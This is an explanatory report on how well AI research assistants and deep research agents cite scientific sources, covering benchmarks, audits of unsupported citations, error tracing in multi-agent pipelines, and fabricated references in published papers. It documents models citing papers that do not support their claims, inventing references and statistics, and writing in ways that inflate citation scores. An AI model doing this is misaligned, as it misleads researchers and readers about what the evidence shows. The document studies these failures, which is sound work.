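GLM-5 with BM25, an old word-matching formula, outscored every version of OpenScholar on the same collection. A more capable model apparently made up for simpler retrieval and the missing steps. The Librarian added another 7 points in biomedicine and 11 in neuroscience. *EMBL AI Librarian* attributes this to better evidence, but the Librarian also searches a different collection, Europe PMC, which specializes in the life sciences. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the collection.

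GLM-5 with the Librarian also scored 76.2 on the mixed questions about biology or neuroscience, whereas the experts' precision and recall on the full mixed set give an F1 of about 43. The model probably scored so much higher because it writes in a way that suits the measure, with a citation on every sentence and wording close to the source, rather than because it is that much more careful than the experts.

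Citation scores also don't measure whether a summary reaches the right conclusion. The EMBL team tested this with 419 claims about interactions between proteins and other molecules in cells, which experts had labelled as supported, refuted or uncertain. OpenScholar's process, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the experts' labels on 43% of the claims. ProClaim, an agent designed for this task, matched 75% with its own search tools and 80% with the Librarian. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenScholar, which was built to write summaries, but its low score suggests that combining retrieved evidence into a verdict is a separate skill.

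According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), Ai2 has also replaced the computer science part of ScholarQABench with a successor, ScholarQA-CS2, which is now one of 11 tests in AstaBench. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 57 agents on these tests, which cover coding and data analysis as well as literature. The suite includes a shared search tool that hides papers published after a fixed date, so that testers can compare agents on the same literature, but many commercial products used their own search instead.

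| System | ScholarQA-CS2 score | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | Not reported |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | Not reported |
| FutureHouse Crow | 81.1 | $0.11 |
| General-purpose agent with GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |

OpenScholar-8B came close to last but was by far the cheapest. Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace led mainly because of their citation scores. Ai2 developed both the test and the top-scoring system, and automatic judges did the grading, so the small gaps between the leading products mean little. The newest model in these results is GPT-5, from August 2025. Several generations have followed it, and current systems would probably score higher.

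On 75 multiple-choice questions from LitQA2, the general-purpose agent with GPT-5 scored 82.7%, with a margin of error of about nine points. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the full set correctly in 2024. Finding every relevant paper was much harder. Bragg and colleagues gave agents 267 descriptions of the papers a researcher might want, mostly in computer science, and the best agent scored 39.7 out of 100. When agents had to compile a table comparing a given set of papers, the best recovered about 43% of the expected content.

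## 2025 to 2026: real papers cited for claims they do not support

An agent that can search rarely invents references, because it can cite papers it has found. Those papers may still not support the claims it cites them for. When Jeong checked the citations of three biomedical search agents in June 2026, citations that did not support the claim were more than ten times as common as fabricated references.

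### Checking existence and support separately

Jeong's benchmark consists of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Because the questions are unsolved, a model can't do well by recalling an answer and its usual source. Three downloadable models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, attempted some of the questions. They could use ten tools, for up to ten rounds, to search PubMed, trial registries and databases of drugs and proteins.

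Jeong first tested whether each of the 4,863 cited identifiers led to a real record, and all but 0.7% did. An automatic judge, GLM-5.1, then used the title and abstract of each real record to rate whether it supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. It rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim at all. A second judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share at 10.6%.

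In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, but the PubMed number it gave led to an eye-disease study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. A reader who opened the link would notice the mistake at once, but a program that only tests whether links work would miss it.

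| Model | Unsupported (main judge) | Unsupported (second judge) | Partly supported (main judge) | Fully supported (main judge) | Real citations judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 3,342 |
| Qwen3.6 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% | 1,210 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 97 |
| All | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 4,649 |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which wrote 72% of the citations. Weighting the three models equally gives an average of about 30%. GLM-5.1 cited little and did worst. It also made up about 15% of its identifiers, mainly trial registration numbers supplied from memory. GLM-5.1 was also the main judge and may have favoured its own work. It found more unsupported citations than the second judge did in the other two models' answers but fewer in its own, although the figure for its own answers is based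 on only 97 citations.

The 15.9% figure for unsupported citations leaves out the largest group, those with partial support. By the main judge's count, only 37.4% of citations fully supported their claims. The second judge was more lenient and rated about 28% as partially supportive, which would leave roughly 60% with full support. Both judges normally read only abstracts, so they may have missed some support in the full text. But when Jeong had 149 citations judged again with the full text, the unsupported share was almost the same, at 16.1%.

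Jeong, who is not a clinician, also labelled 50 citations by hand and found that 6 did not support their claims, compared with 18 for the main judge and 11 for the second. The sample deliberately included many citations that the judges had rejected or disagreed about, so these counts can't be used to estimate the overall rate. That rate is uncertain because the judges may have been too strict, or Jeong may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. All three agreed on most of the blatant cases, such as an environmental chemistry paper cited for a claim about myeloma.

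Citations that did not support their claims were about as common in answers otherwise based on real evidence as in other answers. Of the better-grounded answers with such a citation, 73% also contained one that did support its claim. A reader who finds that one reference supports its claim therefore can't assume that the others do.

The problem was much worse in the reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but the main judge found that about 74% of those papers didn't support the claims they were cited for. Jeong therefore didn't use the reference answers as an answer key. Developers who train or grade models on machine-written answers could be rewarding citations that don't support their claims.

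### Searching less on harder questions

Jeong graded each answer against a checklist of five to eight points, fixed in advance. For the Alzheimer's question, an answer had to state that no treatment aimed specifically at this system had entered a trial for the disease. A question counted as solved if the answer earned at least half of the weighted points.

On a broad set of 1,969 questions, the three models finished without searching 20 to 31% of the time. On 525 harder questions from published research agendas, this rose to 65% for GLM-5.1 and 62% for DeepSeek-V4, but only to 22% for Qwen3.6. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 made no real attempt to answer about as many questions as they didn't search for, which suggests that they mostly gave up instead of answering from memory. Abstaining is reasonable when the evidence is insufficient, but these models had not searched for evidence.

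Tools also made little difference on the 657 questions that all three models had originally failed. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% of them with its tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5, a stronger commercial model, solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. The tools probably helped GPT-5.5 slightly, although Jeong concludes that they gave no measurable advantage. If they had no effect on GPT-5.5, a gap that large would arise only about 3% of the time. The checklist is a weak test of what searching adds, because the judge read the answer and the record of tool calls but did not open the cited papers.

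### Support in commercial products

The citation audit covered only downloadable models. Other researchers have tested commercial deep research agents, which search repeatedly, read what they find and write a long cited report. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model extracted each statement that had a link and merged duplicates. A program then downloaded the linked page, and the model decided whether the page supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that the model judged to be supported.

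| Product (spring 2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |

The last column follows from the other two. Gemini's citations were a little more accurate than OpenAI's, but a Gemini report had about twice as many inaccurate ones because it contained so many more citations. A reader would have had to open more than 130 links to find them all.

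Citation accuracy ignores statements without links, so an agent can score well while leaving most of its report uncited. *DREAM* (2026) gives near-zero citation scores to two open-source agents, one of them built on Claude Opus 4.6, because they rarely cited particular sources for their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimates that 3 to 13% of the web addresses in agents' reports never existed.

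*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions, splits a model's answers into statements and checks each statement against the sources the model gave. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applied it to seven models and 800 questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. With web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

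These two figures for GPT-4o imply that its unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were. If its answers were similar in length, about 60% of the statements in the remaining answers lacked support. A user could therefore get several fully supported answers in a row and then one that is mostly unsupported.

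Newer benchmarks cover more recent products but don't report a comparable rate. *DRACO* (2026), from Perplexity, contains 100 tasks based on requests from the company's users. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42 to 65%, and Perplexity's own product came first. These scores mainly reward a report for citing primary sources, without checking every claim. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. The top system's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although the systems' ranking was stable.

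*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) scored nine current products on 40 tasks. Evidence scores ranged from 39.6 for Qwen Deep Research to 86.1 for ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6. The evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and part of it comes from comparing reports with each other, so 86.1 doesn't mean that 86% of the claims had support. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers least often on evidence, in 59% of comparisons. Still, the products differ enough that one product's result is a poor guide to another's.

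### Where the errors enter

A deep research agent is usually several agents that pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. In each, searcher agents extract or summarize web pages, researcher agents combine the results into cited notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

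Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the text that agent had received, instead of with the original web pages. This separates an agent's own mistakes from those it inherits. Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes about tarovel, the invented drug. The first note, which cites the trial report, gives the fall in blood pressure as 8 units. The second, which cites the registry entry, gives the number of participants as 400. The third says that headaches were common and cites nothing. The orchestrator could then make four kinds of mistake:

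| Orchestrator's sentence | Its citation | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tarovel lowered blood pressure by 18 units. | Trial report | Hallucination, because no note supports it |
| Headaches were common. | Trial report | Reliance on a note without a source |
| Tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units. | None | Missing citation |
| Tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units in 400 people. | Trial report | Incomplete citation |

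The team ran each system on 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. Separately, they looked for sentences in the final reports that needed support but lacked it. They traced each one back from the orchestrator until they reached an agent whose output contained a mistake.

| System | Agent | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
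|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher (extracts) | 3.8% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (extracts) | 6.4% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | 0% |
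| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the final errors, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing rule works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. The rule therefore probably understates how many bad claims started earlier.

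About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. Almost all of the errors from MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation mistakes. In some reports, it cited the internal labels of the reporter's notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's final errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b for every role, while the other two give their orchestrators much stronger models. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they did not test it by swapping the models.

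On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic labels exactly matched the human annotators' consensus labels 76% of the time. The questions were general research tasks, so the shares may differ for agents that read only scientific papers.

Giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so these gains could be due to chance.

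### Claims that combine several sources

Agents in these systems made fewer mistakes when they summarized one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in 0.9% of its summary sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%, while AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a query together, made them in 62.0%. The systems used different models, which may explain some of the difference, but a test of finished scientific reports points to the same conclusion.

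Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. It reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate | Share accurate |
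|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The scientists didn't receive the papers or code that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature themselves, so the figures measure whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them. Kosmos could have cited papers that don't support some of the 23 accurate literature statements. The synthesis figure comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80%. It still matters because a report's conclusions are usually synthesis statements.

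The developer, Edison Scientific, organized this check. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside test in radiation biology, examined three hypotheses from Kosmos, with mixed results. It confirmed one unexpected finding, that the gene CDO1 strongly predicts how cells respond to radiation.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A model given the right paper can still misreport it, often by dropping the limits of a finding. If the tarovel trial report says that the drug lowered blood pressure in 400 adults over 60, a summary might say that tarovel lowers blood pressure. That wording includes younger people too, and the present tense turns one result into a general rule.

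*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested 4,900 summaries by ten models for overgeneralization. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it dropped a quantity or a restriction on who the result applied to, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation the paper did not make. The worst models overgeneralized in up to 73% of summaries.

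They also compared the models' summaries with human-written summaries of the same papers. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that some chatbots were nearly five times more likely to overgeneralize. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of rates. For example, if people overgeneralized in 20% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 55%, less than three times as often.

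According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize when prompted to be accurate as when prompted for a simple summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether that trend has continued.

The human summaries set a high standard. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that experts wrote them and that summaries for the general public might overgeneralize more. General statements aren't always mistakes. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" fairly describes a large body of trials but would overstate the result of one small trial. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople,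 scientists and language models interpret such unquantified statements differently. A scientist may infer unstated limits that a lay reader doesn't.

These errors are hard to catch with the support checks described earlier. The cited paper is the right one and it reports the effect, so a lenient judge will accept the sentence. A strict judge would reject it, along with many harmless simplifications.

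### Answers based on retracted papers

An assistant that accurately cites a retracted paper gets full marks for its citations, as it would for citing the misprinted tarovel review. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The retracted paper exists and supports the claim, but it is inadequate for the user's purpose.

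In September 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four research assistants with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the assistants mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added retraction data to its search, it cited only five in a later test, so most of its earlier failures came from missing retraction data and not from the language model's reading of the papers.

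Models that answer without such data do poorly. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and most of the papers received high marks. In a second test, they asked whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and about two-thirds of the model's replies were positive.

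A retraction doesn't prove that every statement in a paper is false, and an answer can legitimately cite a retracted paper if it mentions the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a work after its retraction, and only 5.4% of them acknowledged it. An assistant can easily do better than these human authors by looking up each paper in a retraction database before citing it. This check will still miss papers that should have been retracted but weren't, and claims in reviews that relied on a paper before its retraction.

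### How often human authors misquote sources

Defenders of these tools reply that researchers also cite papers that don't support their claims, and there is strong evidence that they do. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people had checked about 32,000 citations in medical articles against the original sources. They estimated that 16.9% were inaccurate and that 8.0% had major errors, such as a source that doesn't support the claim or contradicts it. Their 2015 review had put the total at about 25%, but the newer one found no clear improvement over time.

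Jeong's 15.9% includes only citations with no support at all, so it is more comparable to the human rate of 8.0% for major errors than to the human total of 16.9%, which also includes minor errors such as a slightly wrong number. By that comparison, the agents' error rate was about twice that of human authors by the main judge's count and somewhat higher by the second judge's (10.6%). The nearest equivalent to the human total would include the agents' partly supported citations, which would raise their error rate to about 63% by the main judge's count and roughly 40% by the second's.

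Other differences favour the human authors. They wrote about subjects they knew, chose what to claim, and had co-authors, reviewers and editors who could catch mistakes before publication. The agents worked alone on unsolved questions, and Jeong checked their first and only drafts. The agents also ran on downloadable models, which perform worse than the best commercial ones.

In the human studies, people usually compared the claim with the full source, whereas Jeong's judges usually saw only an abstract, so they could miss support elsewhere in the paper. The human studies also vary widely in what they count as an error.

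Tests are fairer when they grade people and systems by the same rules. In the two such tests described earlier, WikiCrow's citations supported its claims more often than Wikipedia's did, and OpenScholar's citations scored about the same as experts'. But neither test compared a system's citations with those in published papers.

Even if deep research agents miscited papers at a similar rate to people, readers would have more errors to find, because agents write reports much faster. A Gemini report in *DeepResearch Bench* had around 25 unsupported citations and took minutes to produce. A researcher may spend months on an article with 50 references, which would contain about four major citation errors at the human rate. The researcher has normally read at least some of the cited papers and can answer questions about them, whereas the user of a deep research agent may not have opened any.

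## 2023 to 2026: invented references reach published papers

Some researchers copy a model's references into their manuscripts without checking that the works exist. If editors and reviewers don't check either, any invented references get published. Two research teams have searched millions of papers for invented references. Both found a steep rise since 2023, but their totals differ widely.

### Two audits of the literature

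The larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three servers where authors post manuscripts before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

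The team searched scholarly databases for the title of every reference. Some real works have no match because the databases lack them or the software misreads the reference. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. If 1,000 of every 100,000 references had no match before 2023 and 1,300 have none now, this method counts 300 as fabricated, but it can't identify which 300.

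These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data:

| Collection | Share of references fabricated | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections for 2025. The number is less exact than it looks because they projected the last third of the year by assuming that the trend continued until December. They consider the estimate conservative because they counted only invented titles and allowed for misspellings.

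The second audit tried to identify individual fabrications. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter published in *The Lancet* in May, covered 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each record. Software compared each reference with the record under its number, and a language model screened out mismatches that looked like formatting errors. The team classified a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of four databases.

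The software flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one flagged reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the software's precision at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The check could not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

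### Why the totals differ

The teams' use of different collections explains only part of the gap. Nearly two-thirds of the August estimate by Zhao and colleagues came from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also searched. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were fabricated. The figures from Topaz and colleagues imply about 0.013% for the last quarter of 2025, a twentieth of that.

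A more likely reason is the choice of references to check. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% without a PubMed identifier, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But an invented article has no PubMed record, so many fabricated references would have been excluded too. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article about the letter, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one reader wrote that publishers' software had probably attached identifiers to many of the fabrications by mistake. If so, the audit mainly caught the references that this software had mislabelled. The same reader described a materials science paper with at least nine invented references, in a journal outside the audit's scope.

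The larger estimate could also be wrong. It would be too high if something other than fabrication made references harder to match after 2022, such as AI tools rewording the titles of real papers. It could also miss fabricated references that several authors had copied from one another, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title.

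*Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill (2026) made a third estimate in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. They worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the same share of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 were affected (65 in just over 4,000), more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

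The 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for the same year. The true share is probably higher, because nobody hand-checked a few hundred other publications that the software marked as risky. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The hand-checked sample is much closer to that result than Topaz and colleagues' rate is, so the 4,046 in the *Lancet* letter is best read as a minimum.

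### Conference papers

Conferences publish most of the important work in computer science, and their reviewers know language models well. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match to a known title. The researchers then searched for those references by hand, stopping at the first fabrication they confirmed in each paper.

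They confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). Of the 295, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, where they made up 3.7% of the papers. The fabrications weren't confined to small workshops, since 105 of those 154 papers had been accepted to the main conference or to Findings, its companion volume. The full number is probably higher, because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues.

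GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reported 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as a mix of real and false details.

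One of the 27 has the title of a real paper but the wrong authors and conference. Under the *Lancet* letter's rule, a reference is fabricated only if its title matches no publication, so this one would be an error. The NeurIPS total therefore isn't directly comparable with the others. Naddaf and Quill mention an even looser count for four other computer science conferences in 2025, where 2 to 6% of papers had references with reworded titles or ones the researchers could not verify.

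### How far AI is responsible

The best evidence that AI caused the rise is its timing. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unmatched references barely moved for almost three years, then climbed after ChatGPT appeared. They also estimated how much of the text in arXiv abstracts came from language models, and found that subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same pattern held for individual papers. That correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained, but it is hard to think of another cause that would fit both the timing and the pattern.

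The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it began then because chatbots could by that time search the web and generate references from what they found. That explanation fits poorly with the evidence, described earlier, that models with search tools rarely invent references. Researchers may instead have started using chatbots for references later than for editing prose.

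The *Lancet* audit provides less evidence about the cause because its data start in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Practical Neurology reports that the researchers named three possible causes: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of fake papers). These overlap, since a paper mill can also use a language model.

A fabricated reference is weaker evidence that a particular author used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy one from Google Scholar or reference-management software without using a language model themselves. Ansari found that a NeurIPS paper cited an invented paper on depth estimation, and that the same reference had already appeared in the first version of an unrelated preprint. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference in training and repeated it, but the NeurIPS authors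 could equally have copied it from the preprint.

### The retracted PNAS commentary

Some authors have explained what happened. On 6 July 2026 PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary it had published on 29 September 2025 about immune structures in the membranes around the ageing brain. According to the journal's notice, as described in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?") by 李 and 梅 (2026), the editors became aware after publication of references that they could not verify.

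The two authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result before submitting. The commentary had between ten and twenty references, most of which were not in public databases.

The task needed no judgment, because every identifier leads to one PubMed record, and copying the authors, title and journal from it gives a correct reference. A language model that doesn't open the record has to guess those details, since the digits don't indicate the paper's subject.

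If the identifiers were right, the authors had chosen real papers and the software replaced them with invented ones. That is less serious than inventing support for a claim, but readers could not have told the difference, because the printed references did not match real papers in either case. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which PNAS prohibits, so it isn't clear whether the journal would have retracted the commentary for the references alone.

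Formatting also came up in *Retraction*, in which the *PLOS One* Editors (2026) withdrew a paper on materials for docking spacecraft because they could not find many of its references, including the first eight. The first author blamed several things, among them "intelligence tools used to compile and format the reference list". The authors offered a corrected list, but the editors considered the errors too extensive for a correction. An author who thinks of AI as a formatting tool may see no reason to recheck sources they have already chosen.

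In July, PLOS One published a second notice titled *Retraction* (2026), for a paper on producing a bacterial toxin. The editors listed eight references they could not find, three that seemed to contain errors and eight that seemed irrelevant where the paper cited them. Checking whether each title exists would have caught only the eight they could not find.

李 and 梅 describe a high-school student's paper that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026. The student had used AI to find and understand references without checking them, and the journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review. *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* after they could not explain how several fake references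 had got into it.

### Retraction, correction and penalties

Such retractions are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, so publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810. But the team counted in February 2026, and because the rate had been rising, many of the affected papers were only months old. PNAS took nine months to retract its commentary. The percentage is therefore a better measure of how little publishers had done by then than of how many papers they will eventually correct.

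Researchers disagree about whether publishers should retract every paper that contains a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued for retracting them all in a commentary accompanying the *Lancet* letter. They wrote that authors are responsible for everything in their papers and that retractions might make others check more carefully. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz takes a similar view. He noted that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though one had 18 out of 30. He would correct the papers with one or two if those references are incidental.

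The argument for retraction is strongest for literature reviews, where the cited studies are the data. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, have proposed treating invented references in these reviews as fabricated data, which is a form of misconduct. PLOS does not automatically classify a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct by definition requires intent, which universities have to judge.

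Authors can face consequences even without a finding of misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She does not let those authors resubmit. After a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong, the paper's senior author gave up a post as associate dean, and his university said the doctoral student who wrote it with him would face disciplinary procedures. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because the author may have copied the reference from a source that already contained the mistake. They prefer tools that let authors check a manuscript before submitting it.

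### Credit for papers nobody wrote

Invented references often name real people. In March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson to apologize for a paper in the journal that cited work she had never written. The paper, since retracted, had falsely cited six scholars, including Richardson, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Richardson suspects that most such references go undiscovered.

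Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a work attributed to him. Its title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it was listed as published in *Nature*. The journal later corrected the reference.

Zhao and colleagues measured the pattern on arXiv. Authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile. The researchers they did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. To avoid confusing people with the same name, the team accepted a match only if the citing paper was close to the named researcher's own field, which would probably exclude a case like Cabanac's.

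The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If language models suggested those references, AI could be shifting credit towards well-known scientists on a much larger scale than the fabrications alone suggest. The evidence for this is indirect. Authors who are new to a subject tend to cite its famous papers with or without AI, and papers with fabricated references had less experienced authors on average.

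### How the errors spread

Moderation at arXiv keeps out some fabricated references. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, a far higher share than in accepted ones. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

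Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work, which would mean that publishers stop most of them. The bioRxiv study's less favourable finding could also be right, because the study followed only preprints that a journal had accepted, leaving out manuscripts that editors rejected over their references. Journals seem to remove few of the remaining fabrications after they accept a paper.

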